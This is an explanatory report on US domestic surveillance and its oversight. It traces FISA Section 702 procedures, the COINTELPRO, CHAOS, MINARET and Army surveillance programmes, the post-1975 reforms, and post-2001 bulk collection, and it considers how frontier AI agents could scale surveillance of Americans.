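# Safeguards against AI-enabled domestic surveillance: lessons from the history of US intelligence oversight

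## What is domestic surveillance, and who is meant to check it?

Domestic surveillance is a government's monitoring of people inside its own country. It includes reading their messages, recording whom they call, tracking where they go, and searching existing records for such information. In the United States, the police do some of this under ordinary criminal law, and intelligence agencies do some under separate, mostly secret procedures. Since the 1970s, Congress, the courts and the agencies have developed rules to keep powers meant for foreign threats from being used on Americans. Those rules date from a time when an agency had to pay a person to read each file. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, can read and link records about millions of people at little cost.

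### Foreign intelligence and domestic policing

American law separates foreign intelligence from policing. Foreign intelligence agencies gather information about other governments, terrorist groups and similar threats so that officials can act on it, and they seldom have to defend their methods at a trial. Police investigate crimes, and a person they charge can contest the evidence in court. The rules are looser for foreign intelligence, partly because foreigners abroad have little protection under the US Constitution.

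The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts communications. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and the National Security Act of 1947 denies it police powers and any internal security role. The military also has its own intelligence units, though the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 keeps troops out of most civilian law enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security guards the borders, enforces immigration law and runs an intelligence office, so much of its work concerns people on American soil. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the main federal police force and also hunts spies and terrorists at home. Because it does both, Congress has placed limits on its searches of intelligence data that do not apply to other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702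 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

The surveillance rules that apply to someone depend heavily on whether they are a "US person". The term covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. Analysts often do not know who is behind an email address, so under NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), they presume that someone in the United States is a US person, and that someone abroad or in an unknown place is not, unless there is reason to believe otherwise.

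The line between foreign and domestic was never clear, and email blurs it further. NSA's procedures define a foreign communication as one with at least one party outside the United States, so a message from an American in Ohio to someone in Istanbul counts as foreign.

### Warrants, targets and bulk collection

A communication has content, which is what people say or write, and metadata, which is the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. American law has generally protected content more strongly, but metadata can also reveal a lot. For example, repeated calls to a cancer clinic suggest that the caller or someone close to them may have cancer, even without a record of what was said.

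A warrant is a judge's order permitting a search. To get one in a criminal case, the police must show probable cause, meaning sworn facts that give reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set a different test for wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, and created a secret court, the FISA court, to apply it. An agency must show this court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the phone or account in question.

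Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each one. Once a year the FISA court approves a "certification", a package of intelligence topics and procedures. The agencies then choose the targets themselves, and US communications companies must help. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, gives an estimated 606 targets under probable-cause orders in 2025, 49 of them US persons. Under Section 702 there were 349,823 targets, a fifth more than the year before, none of whom may be a US person.

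ODNI calls Section 702 targeted because an analyst must make a separate decision about each address or phone number. Bulk collection means gathering a whole body of data without first choosing the people it concerns, and neither Section 702 nor the probable-cause parts of FISA permit it. "Targeted" describes only how collection starts, so collection from some 350,000 targets, each writing to many people, can be very large and still count as targeted.

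Agencies also obtain information in two ways that these rules do not cover. They collect it under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that governs most intelligence collection outside FISA, and they buy personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that orders already in force run until they expire. It adds that lawmakers and congressional aides have said the FISA court approved another year of collection in March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Congress had still not renewed the law by 4 December, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) appeared.

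### One email, from sending to report

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Keller, an American citizen and retired pump engineer in Ohio, writes to Tarik, a Turkish purchasing agent in Istanbul who has asked her about seals for industrial pumps. She answers his question in two paragraphs. In a third, she mentions a daughter's operation and a protest in Columbus the previous Saturday.

Before Ruth writes anything, NSA analysts suspect Tarik of buying parts for a weapons programme. They may target him without a court ruling on him individually if they judge that he is not a US person, is outside the United States, and is likely to have, receive or send foreign intelligence on an approved topic. In 2025 the topics were foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the drug trade. Three analysts review each proposal, according to the intelligence agencies' booklet of March 2026, *Section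 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, and the Justice Department reviews a record of every decision.

The government then directs Tarik's American email provider to hand over the messages to and from his address. The company can challenge the directive before the FISA court. If it complies, the government receives Ruth's email with the rest. This is called incidental collection, because the agency acquires an American's messages only as a result of her contact with a foreign target. The rules forbid NSA from targeting Tarik in order to read Ruth's email. They also bar it from collecting messages that merely mention a target, so if Ruth had mentioned Tarik's address in an email to her sister, NSA would have to destroy that email on finding it.

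Incidentally collected messages can be useful to the agencies. Their paper *Incidental Collection in a Targeted Intelligence Program* describes an American consultant, in much the same position as Ruth, who does not know that a foreign client's project involves weapons components. The intercepted messages let the FBI warn the consultant.

Ruth's email is then stored in a restricted database under minimisation procedures, which are rules on how long an agency keeps Americans' information, who may see it and when a report may name them. NSA staff must destroy information about a US person at the earliest practicable point at which they can identify it as clearly irrelevant. They have to look at an email to judge that, so an email that nobody opens can stay in the database. The usual limit is five years from the end of the certification. Since a certification can last a year, a message that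 arrives on its first day may remain for six years. NSA may keep encrypted messages for longer, along with material that a lawsuit requires it to preserve.

The NSA can pass raw messages to the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center if those agencies have named the target as one of interest. The FBI receives messages for about 3 per cent of targets, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). Three per cent of the 2025 total would be roughly 10,500 people and groups, plus anyone who wrote to them.

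Months later, an FBI agent investigating Tarik's network types Ruth's address into the system. This is a query, a search of data that the agency already holds. The query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. In the booklet, the agencies break that standard into three parts: a narrow search, an authorised purpose, and a factual basis for expecting a result. The agent does not need a warrant. But because Ruth is a US person, the agent must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or an attorney, and the Justice Department audits the search within 180 days.

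Suppose NSA then writes a report on Tarik. It will normally mask Ruth's name, replacing it with a label such as "a named U.S. person". An official who receives the report can ask NSA to unmask the name but must show a need to know it. NSA can also include the name from the start if readers need it to understand the intelligence, or pass evidence of a crime to the police. In 2025, NSA unmasked 24,487 identities at other agencies' request, nearly double the 2024 figure. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure, so it is poor evidence that officials are becoming more curious about individuals.

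If the FBI suspects that Ruth is knowingly working for a foreign power, it cannot target Ruth under Section 702. It has to ask the FISA court for an individual order, and it may use the email to Tarik to support the request.

The query is the most disputed step. The agencies argue that they acquired the email lawfully, that the search retrieves only what a foreign target sent, received or held, and that waiting for a court would make warnings come too late. Critics object that the government would have needed a court order to read Ruth's mail if Tarik had lived in Cleveland. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants the FBI to get a warrant before it looks at Americans' messages in the database (EFF 2026). Restore the Fourth's *Is FISA 702 A Domestic Surveillance Program* (2026) puts the number of Americans' communications that the programme collects at "millions".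 Nobody outside government can check that figure, and the agencies concede in their booklet that they have found no accurate way to estimate how many of Americans' messages they collect incidentally. Without such an estimate, it is hard to support a claim that the intrusion is either large or small.

### Who checks the agencies

Several bodies are supposed to notice if an agency breaks these rules:

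- The FISA court, which consists of eleven federal district judges whom the Chief Justice designates, approves individual orders and yearly certifications and can narrow or stop a programme. Ordinary courts come in when prosecutors use the material. This is rare: the government gave notice that it meant to use certain FISA information in six criminal proceedings in 2025.
- The intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress write the law and receive regular reports, including reports of violations.
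- Within the executive branch, agency lawyers, compliance officers and inspectors general examine the work. Justice Department and ODNI staff carry out reviews at least every two months, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a separate federal body, receives reports on the programme.
- Journalists and whistleblowers can tell the public what official overseers missed or kept secret.

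The official overseers rely heavily on what the agencies tell them. The FISA court hears applications for individual orders without the target present, although it can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy. Agencies must report every violation that they or the Justice Department identify, but violations that both miss can go unreported. The court still sometimes refuses government requests. In January 2025 it turned down an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause. The next month it rejected a new drug-trafficking certification, and approved it in April only after the government tightened the NSA and CIA rules on Americans' information.

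### Frontier models and AI agents

Nearly every protection in Ruth's case assumes that a person decides to look at something. A frontier model is software, trained on very large amounts of text, images and code, that can summarise, translate, compare and draw inferences from material it has not seen before. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools. Given a goal, it runs searches, opens files, writes code, examines the results and chooses its next step, with little human direction.

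An FBI agent with one woman's address can read her letters, but an official with an AI agent could have it search every stored message, pick out the Americans who mention a protest, match them with location records and write a page on each person. The rules for querying Section 702 data would forbid that search because it is neither narrow nor aimed at foreign intelligence, but they do not cover records that an agency has bought from a data broker.

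According to Salvaggio (2025) in *The AI State is a Surveillance State*, a federal advisory committee warned in the early 1970s of "dragnet behavior", the screening of a whole population to find a few people with some chosen trait, and of dossiers that officials could assemble from scattered records. Its members took some comfort that no technical structure for building such dossiers existed. Salvaggio argues that this reassurance no longer holds, because a model trained on government data becomes a central database in its own right. This argument overemphasizes training, because an agent can search each database in place and combine the results. Keeping government data out of training would therefore not prevent such dossiers.

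Some existing rules already bear on AI surveillance tools. FBI staff need an attorney's approval before they run a batch of queries. NSA's minimisation procedures class machine sorting and labelling as "processing", but that term excludes a machine's use of information for intelligence analysis without human review. On that wording, software that labels an email "pumps" is processing it, but software that uses the email to put its sender on a watch list is doing more than processing, even if nobody reads the message. AI can also help with oversight. NSA already combines machine learning with human review to audit its analysts' queries.

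Which safeguards in law, institutions or the software itself could stop American agencies from using these models to watch Americans at scale? And where the law falls short, do AI companies add any protection by limiting their products through policies, contracts, technical controls or training? The main test of such company limits so far is the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was partly over the meaning of "mass domestic surveillance".

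## How did US agencies spy on Americans before 1975, and how was it found out?

From the 1940s to the early 1970s, the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Army all gathered information on Americans who had broken no law. Most of the public record comes from the Senate's Church Committee, which Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, chaired in 1975 and 1976. Its report *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) counted over 500,000 domestic intelligence files at FBI headquarters alone. Four programmes, one from each agency, show how officials justified the spying, what it took to carry out and how it ended.

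### The FBI's COINTELPRO

The FBI traced its authority to President Franklin Roosevelt, who in 1936 asked its director, J. Edgar Hoover, for "a broad picture" of fascist and communist activity. In a public directive in 1939, Roosevelt asked police forces to send the FBI any information they had on "subversive activities", and later presidents renewed the mandate. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York recounted this history in its ruling in *Socialist Workers Party v. Attorney General of US* (1986), a lawsuit brought by a small Trotskyist party.

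Through COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", the FBI went beyond watching groups and tried to disrupt them and discredit their members. The program began in 1956 with the Communist Party, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, and expanded to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the student and antiwar "New Left" in 1968. FBI chiefs turned to these tactics partly because they believed the law and recent court decisions left them unable to control dissidents.

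FBI agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, putting them at risk of attack. They wrote to a Chicago gang leader that the Black Panthers supposedly had "a hit out for you", hoping the gang would retaliate. One memorandum recommended more interviews with activists to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox".

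The FBI used similar methods against Martin Luther King from late 1963 until his death in 1968. After King's "I have a dream" speech, the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division described him as the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". Agents bugged his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording, with a note that King and his advisers took as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. The FBI also tried to discredit him with members of Congress, churches, universities and foreign leaders. In early 1968 headquarters told field offices that King was a target because he might later abandon nonviolence and unite the black nationalist movement.

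For ordinary surveillance, the FBI relied more on informants than on wiretaps. In a random sample of its domestic intelligence cases, 83 per cent involved informants and 5 per cent electronic surveillance. It budgeted over $7 million for domestic security informants in fiscal year 1976, more than twice what it spent on informants against organised crime. The FBI ended COINTELPRO in April 1971, a few weeks after burglars stole documents that exposed it.

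### What the 1986 totals measure

The large numbers that writers often quote as the toll of COINTELPRO come from a federal court's 1986 findings in a lawsuit by the Socialist Workers Party. They cover only what the FBI did to the party and its youth wing, and they include much that was not part of COINTELPRO. Hamadanchy (2026), in *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy*, repeated them to a House task force as COINTELPRO's toll on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and attributed them to the court.

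| | Hamadanchy, for all of COINTELPRO | The court, for one party and its youth wing | Years the court's figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | At least 204 | At least 204 at offices, 4 at homes | 1945–1966 |
| Informants | 1,300 | About 1,300 | 1960–1976 |
| Documents taken or photographed | 12,600 | At least 9,864 | 1945–1966 |
| Wiretap-days | 20,000 | About 20,000 | 1943–1954 |
| Bug-days | 12,000 | About 12,000 | 1943–1963 |

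Nearly all the wiretapping and bugging of the party took place by the early 1950s, before COINTELPRO existed. The court awarded nothing for it because the party had not met the procedural requirements for that claim. COINTELPRO included 57 disruption operations that targeted or affected the party, and the court found that 17 of them caused harm. It awarded the party $264,000 in total for the disruption, the break-ins and the informants.

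The usual claim therefore wrongly attributes to COINTELPRO taps and burglaries that the FBI carried out as part of its wider investigation. It also understates the FBI's activity, because the party and its youth wing together had fewer than 3,000 members in any year from 1960 to 1976, and the FBI was watching many larger groups at the same time.

### The CIA's Operation CHAOS

Congress had denied the CIA any internal security role, so the agency needed a foreign intelligence reason to study American protesters. Operation CHAOS, which began in 1967, was supposed to find out whether foreigners were involved in the movement against the Vietnam War. Officers collected information on Americans who might have foreign links. They indexed some 300,000 people in a computer system and opened separate files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups.

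At its height, CHAOS had a staff of about fifty. They could draw on other operations, including one that opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. In a related project, the CIA trained agents for work abroad by having them infiltrate radical groups in the United States. The agency shut CHAOS down in March 1974.

### The NSA's MINARET watch lists

The NSA had no charter from Congress. Its general counsel maintained that no statute limited its interception work, and that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, did not apply when the agency intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes how the NSA came to search those messages for Americans' names.

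A senior official described a watch list as holding names, places and events for analysts to "keep in mind as they scan large volumes of material". In the early 1960s the lists mainly covered travel to Cuba and other communist countries, and threats to the president. In 1967 the Defense Department asked the NSA to look for foreign influence on civil disturbances, and other agencies began submitting the names of antiwar and civil rights activists. In 1969 the NSA formalised the lists under the code name MINARET and extended them to Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", even if they had no foreign link.

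About 1,200 Americans appeared on the civil-disturbance lists over the years. The programme needed few extra staff because the NSA was already monitoring the channels and its analysts were already reading the messages. Between 1969 and 1973, the NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports based on Americans' names. The Church Committee found no evidence in the reports of significant foreign support for, or control of, domestic dissidents.

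A second list, which included the names of 450 Americans, came from the federal narcotics bureau and shows how one agency could use another's powers. The bureau wanted to listen to callers arranging drug deals from public phones in New York, but concluded that it could not legally tap the phones. It asked the NSA to monitor the international links instead, which gave the NSA access to calls from cities all over the country.

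MINARET ended in the autumn of 1973, after Attorney General Elliot Richardson said the watch lists were of "questionable legality". NSA director Lew Allen replied that the agency had collected the Americans' messages as "an incidental and unintended act" while intercepting foreign communications. The word "incidental" is hard to justify, because analysts had picked out the messages by looking for Americans' names.

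### The Army's CONUS Intel

The Army had a plausible reason to gather intelligence in the continental United States (CONUS), since presidents could send troops to control riots and commanders wanted warning. But its collectors sought anything that "related even remotely" to people or groups active in places with "the potential" for disorder, which describes almost any American city.

Army agents went to a Halloween party for primary-school children in Washington because they thought a local dissident might be there. They monitored protests by welfare mothers in Milwaukee, infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado and attended a priests' conference on birth control. They also kept files on Senator Adlai Stevenson and Congressman Abner Mikva, who had gone to peaceful political meetings that the Army was watching.

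The Church Committee estimated that the Army's surveillance files covered 100,000 Americans and about as many organisations. Accounts of the programme usually say it had about 1,500 agents, but that figure is less certain than the committee's estimate. Several commands stored their information on computers, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the programme catalogued computerised files on incidents and individuals. The Army ended the programme in 1971 after a former officer exposed it.

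Joseph Califano, who had handled urban unrest for President Johnson, later doubted that such intelligence had helped. He told the committee that officials had mostly needed to know the geography of the cities, and that their attempts to predict violence had not succeeded.

### How the programmes came to light

Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, described CONUS Intel in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. Senator Sam Ervin then investigated, according to Wikipedia's article *Church Committee*, and his subcommittee published its findings in 1973.

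A burglary exposed COINTELPRO, the FBI's disruption programmes. On 8 March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, took its files and sent copies to newspapers and members of Congress. The FBI concluded that the theft had compromised the programmes and discontinued them on 28 April, but its directive still allowed similar operations in exceptional cases.

MINARET first came to light inside the government in 1973, when Justice Department lawyers preparing a criminal prosecution had to find out whether any agency had used electronic surveillance in the case. The NSA reported that it had, and the government dropped the prosecution. Until then, the head of the department's criminal division had not known that the watch lists existed. Years of internal supervision had not uncovered them, and the prosecution did so only because the government wanted to put someone on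 trial. Most people on the lists never faced charges, so they had no such chance to find out.

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had run a "massive, illegal domestic intelligence operation" against the antiwar movement. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up the Church Committee, which could subpoena documents and witnesses. By Hamadanchy's count, the committee held 126 full meetings and 40 subcommittee hearings and interviewed 800 people over sixteen months.

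The committee's investigators went beyond press reports and examined the agencies' own memoranda. Hersh had estimated that the CIA had files on 10,000 Americans. The committee reported 7,200 files and a much larger index, based on March 1975 testimony to a separate presidential commission on the CIA. At its hearings, the committee disclosed that private cable companies had been giving the NSA copies of millions of international telegrams since 1945. One committee member, Senator Philip Hart, said that his children had told him for years what the FBI was doing, and that he had assured them they were wrong.

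### How often insiders objected

Very few officials objected on legal grounds. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, drafted a plan in 1970 that included burglary and illegal mail opening. Huston answered no when asked whether anyone involved had objected that these acts were illegal or unconstitutional. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's Intelligence Division for ten years, testified that he never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful or ethical. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal but worried about its "flap potential", meaning the embarrassment if it came out.

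Some officials did question or limit the surveillance, though not always successfully. An FBI field office reported that one of King's advisers was not a Communist sympathiser, but headquarters ordered it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist. The CIA pulled out of the NSA's drug monitoring in February 1973 after deciding that the monitoring was law enforcement, and the NSA ended it four months later. Allen suspended the distribution of MINARET messages before the Attorney General had ruled on them. In 1943, an earlier Attorney General had ordered Hoover to abolish a list of people to detain in wartime because no statute authorised it, but Hoover renamed the list and kept it.

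Internal approval was not much of a check either. The Church Committee found that, with few exceptions, the agencies' own chains of command had properly authorised the activities it reviewed. FBI headquarters approved the burglaries of the Socialist Workers Party's New York offices. According to a 1966 internal memorandum, the FBI sought no outside permission for burglaries because they were "clearly illegal", and it kept the paperwork in a "Do Not File" system so that staff could later destroy it. Hoover ended the practice in a note at the bottom of the same memorandum. Requiring a supervisor's signature does little if the supervisor wants the operation and nobody outside the agency can see the record.

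### The causes the committee named

The first cause the committee cited was vague mandates. In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson had warned that "subversive", unlike murder or larceny, had no definite standard, and that people in office tend to apply it to anyone who wants to replace them. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections. A report from the first year found that it tended to "steer clear" of Communists, and nothing later contradicted that finding.

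The search for foreign influence widened surveillance in a similar way. An agency asked to find out whether foreigners control a protest movement has a reason to study everyone in it, and can treat finding no foreign control as grounds to look harder. Huston described the risk as moving from the "kid with a bomb" to the one with a picket sign, and then to the one with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

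The agencies hid the programmes from the courts and often from their own superiors. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and CIA correctly told President Nixon in writing that mail opening was illegal, but falsely claimed that it had stopped. They proposed to start it again. Nixon agreed, then withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters anyway. Congress seldom asked how the agencies were spending their money.

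Presidents of both parties also wanted the information this surveillance produced. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Eisenhower received reports on the social contacts of Eleanor Roosevelt and a Supreme Court justice. The Kennedy administration had the FBI wiretap a congressional staff member and a law firm. Johnson asked for checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964, and Nixon's wiretaps gave the White House political and personal gossip. A safeguard that relied on the president's restraint would have failed under every president from Roosevelt to Nixon.

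The agencies argued that the work prevented violence, and the Church Committee accepted that some of it had. Informants had revealed plans to ambush police officers and to dynamite two city blocks. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that only 1.3 per cent of some 17,500 FBI investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. In about 2 per cent, the FBI learned in advance of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that the study concentrated on individuals and neglected groups. The auditors replied that their sample of group files had also shown little advance knowledge of violence. The committee concluded that the FBI should investigate conduct, not ideas or associations. It also concluded that exposure would not prevent a repeat without new laws.

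### How the need for people limited the scale

The Socialist Workers Party case best shows how much labour this surveillance took. In 1960, 52 of the party's 466 members were FBI informants. Each reported on every meeting they attended to an FBI agent, who had to supervise the informant and handle the reports. The FBI paid its informants on the party and its youth wing $1.68 million between 1960 and 1976, or about $100,000 a year. In a typical burglary, three agents went in at night, two to search and one to take photographs, while others kept watch outside. They obtained an average of about 47 documents per known break-in. Agents also interviewed members' landlords and employers every 45 days, just to keep the addresses and jobs on the detention list up to date.

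Collecting names was much easier than learning about the people. The CIA had separate files on only about one in forty of the people in its CHAOS index. Much of the material that reached Washington was poor because nobody had assessed it properly. James Ahern, a police chief in New Haven, said the FBI reports that led the government to station troops near the city were mostly "unsorted and unevaluated" rumours, many of which local police had already dismissed.

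The agencies opened hundreds of thousands of files, but they had too few staff to study everyone closely, so they had to choose. Many people also had to know about the work, and any of them could talk, as Pyle did.

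## Which reforms followed, and why did they not prevent bulk collection after 2001?

Between 1974 and 1981, Congress and three presidents wrote rules for the agencies whose abuses had become public. Those rules were still in force when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Within weeks the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and continued for fourteen years.

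### How the reforms work

The Privacy Act of 1974 grew out of worries about government computers more than about spies. Salvaggio traces it to the federal advisory committee that had warned about dossiers and proposed principles for handling personal data. The Act covers records about citizens and permanent residents that an agency looks up by name or another identifier. The agency must publish a description of each set of records, let people see and correct their own, and get a person's consent before passing a record on. Agencies may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, for example by joining a protest.

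The Act's exemptions are broad. An agency may keep records of protest if they fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. It may share data without consent for a "routine use", which it defines itself and which only has to be compatible with its reason for collecting the data. The CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt whole sets of records from much of the Act, and any agency can withhold classified records from the people they describe.

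The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says in the podcast *Unearthing and Reckoning with the Intelligence Excesses of the Cold War* (Feinberg, Hochman and colleagues, 2026) that oversight before then was so informal that a legislator might take a friend at the CIA to dinner and ask what the agency was doing. The committees can demand documents, hold closed hearings and authorise budgets. Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", but members may not tell the public what they learn in secret.

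Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI in 1976. Agents could now open a full domestic security investigation only if they had specific facts suggesting that a person or group was, or might be, involved in illegal force or violence. This standard was close to the one the Church Committee had recommended. Congress considered putting such limits into law but never did, so any later Attorney General could rewrite them.

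Before FISA was passed in 1978, presidents approved national security wiretaps on their own authority. Under FISA, an agency sets out sworn facts about the target, a senior official certifies that the purpose is foreign intelligence, and the Attorney General approves the application. Justice Department lawyers then take it to a FISA court judge. The court's own legal staff look for flaws, but they do not argue against the government as an opposing lawyer would. Former judges of the court told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), that they were comfortable hearing only the government's side on individual wiretaps. They said they would have made better decisions about new surveillance programmes if they had heard both sides.

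Executive Order 12333 sets the executive branch's own rules for intelligence work. President Ford issued the first version in 1976, President Carter replaced it in 1978, and President Reagan signed the present order in 1981. An agency may collect information about US persons only under procedures that its head writes and the Attorney General approves. No court supervises this collection, and the order allows bulk collection overseas, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains. In one such programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

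### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a project called Total Information Awareness. Its head, the retired admiral John Poindexter, wanted to find terrorists through the everyday records their planning would leave, such as visa applications, car rentals, plane tickets and chemical purchases. Software would search these records for suspicious patterns and only then identify the people behind them. Private companies held most of the data, and almost everyone in the country appeared in it.

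The software could flag innocent people. David Jensen, one of the project's researchers, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result", as Sniffen (2004) reported in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*.

The Total Information Awareness (TIA) project was not classified, so critics could attack it before it was finished. In September 2003 Congress cut off its funding and closed Poindexter's office. But the same law let intelligence agencies keep developing "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, under a classified annex. Secrecy News's *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed out the exception that week. Senator Daniel Inouye defended the exception, saying the surviving programmes had all the civil liberties safeguards of other foreign intelligence work.

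Several parts survived:

- The core prototype, which was meant to tie the other tools together, moved to a research office at NSA headquarters under the new name Basketball.
- Genoa II, a related set of analysis tools, went to the same office and became Topsail.
- Some of the 18 data-mining projects known as Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery also continued, according to people who told Sniffen they had direct knowledge of the contracts.

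The new names come from documents that the journalist Shane Harris obtained and described in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. Harris could not establish whether the NSA ever used the tools on Americans' communications. At a public hearing in 2006, Senator Ron Wyden asked three intelligence chiefs whether Poindexter's projects had moved elsewhere. Two said they did not know, and the third, the former NSA director Michael Hayden, offered to answer in closed session.

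Congress did restrict the surviving tools, allowing agencies to deploy them only overseas or "wholly against non-United States citizens". That wording did not protect permanent residents, whom other surveillance rules treat as US persons.

The National Research Council concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that Congress had driven the data mining out of public view and ended the work on privacy safeguards. That work included a "privacy appliance", which engineers at the PARC research centre in California were designing to sit between an analyst and a database. It would have blocked searches that could identify ordinary citizens, released names only to authorised users and kept a log that nobody could alter. The appliance was unproven, and the council noted that protecting databases separately does not protect the people in them once someone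 merges the data. After 2003, there was no public project left in which to solve that problem.

### Stellar Wind and the 2004 confrontation

In October 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the surveillance programme Stellar Wind without seeking the FISA court's approval. After the attacks, the White House had asked Hayden, then NSA director, whether the agency could do more. He said it could not under existing law, then listed what would be useful and technically feasible. The programme grew out of that list, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and ODNI.

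The NSA intercepted calls and emails entering or leaving the country if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. It also collected phone and internet metadata in bulk.

FISA made it a crime to conduct electronic surveillance without statutory authority, so the White House needed a legal argument for the programme. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote one alone, and his supervisor did not know about the programme. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict a president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security, and that Congress had not clearly tried to. His memorandum omitted a FISA provision that allows warrantless surveillance for 15 days after Congress declares war. That provision suggests that Congress did mean to limit such surveillance in wartime.

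Bush renewed the order about every 45 days, each time with a new assessment of the terrorist threat. Staff called these the "scary memos". If a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, CIA lawyers asked analysts for more threat information. A review meant to test whether the emergency continued was thus used to build the case for renewal.

Yoo left in 2003. Two other Justice Department lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, examined the memoranda and found that some of the NSA's activities were not accurately described in them. They persuaded the Deputy Attorney General, James Comey, and then, on 4 March 2004, the Attorney General, John Ashcroft. Later that day Ashcroft went into hospital with pancreatitis, and Comey took over as acting Attorney General. The current order was due to expire on 11 March.

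On 9 March Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that refusing to approve the programme would put "thousands" of lives at risk. The next evening the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to see Ashcroft in intensive care, with a renewal for him to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. By Comey's account, Ashcroft told the visitors his legal objections, then said these did not matter because he was not the Attorney General, and pointed to Comey.

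Bush renewed the order on 11 March anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Attorney General. In the new text, Bush asserted that his powers as commander in chief overrode FISA. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. The FBI director, Robert Mueller, wrote that he would have to withdraw the FBI from the programme, and would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March, and on 17 March he agreed to modify or end the activities that the Justice Department considered unlawful.

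One of these was the bulk collection of internet metadata, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. It stopped for about four months and resumed after Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the FISA court approved it in July 2004, with restrictions, under a part of FISA written for devices that record the numbers a phone dials. The lawyers had forced the president to find a better legal basis for the collection.

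### Phone records and the meaning of "relevant"

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The article did not report the bulk collection of phone records, but the telephone companies supplying those records grew nervous, and the government sought a court order to cover the companies. As the legal basis it chose Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation. In March 2006 Congress renewed Section 215 and added a requirement that the items be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Government lawyers were already planning to use the section for the phone records, but nobody mentioned that in the public debate.

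Two months later the government told the FISA court that all the records were relevant because the NSA's method of analysis worked only if it had them in bulk. On this reading, any records become relevant once an agency has a tool that needs to search all of them. The privacy board later said that the same argument would cover emails, bank accounts, hotel bookings and library loans. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order with no opinion explaining why. The court did not write an opinion justifying the programme until August 2013, after the public had learned of it.

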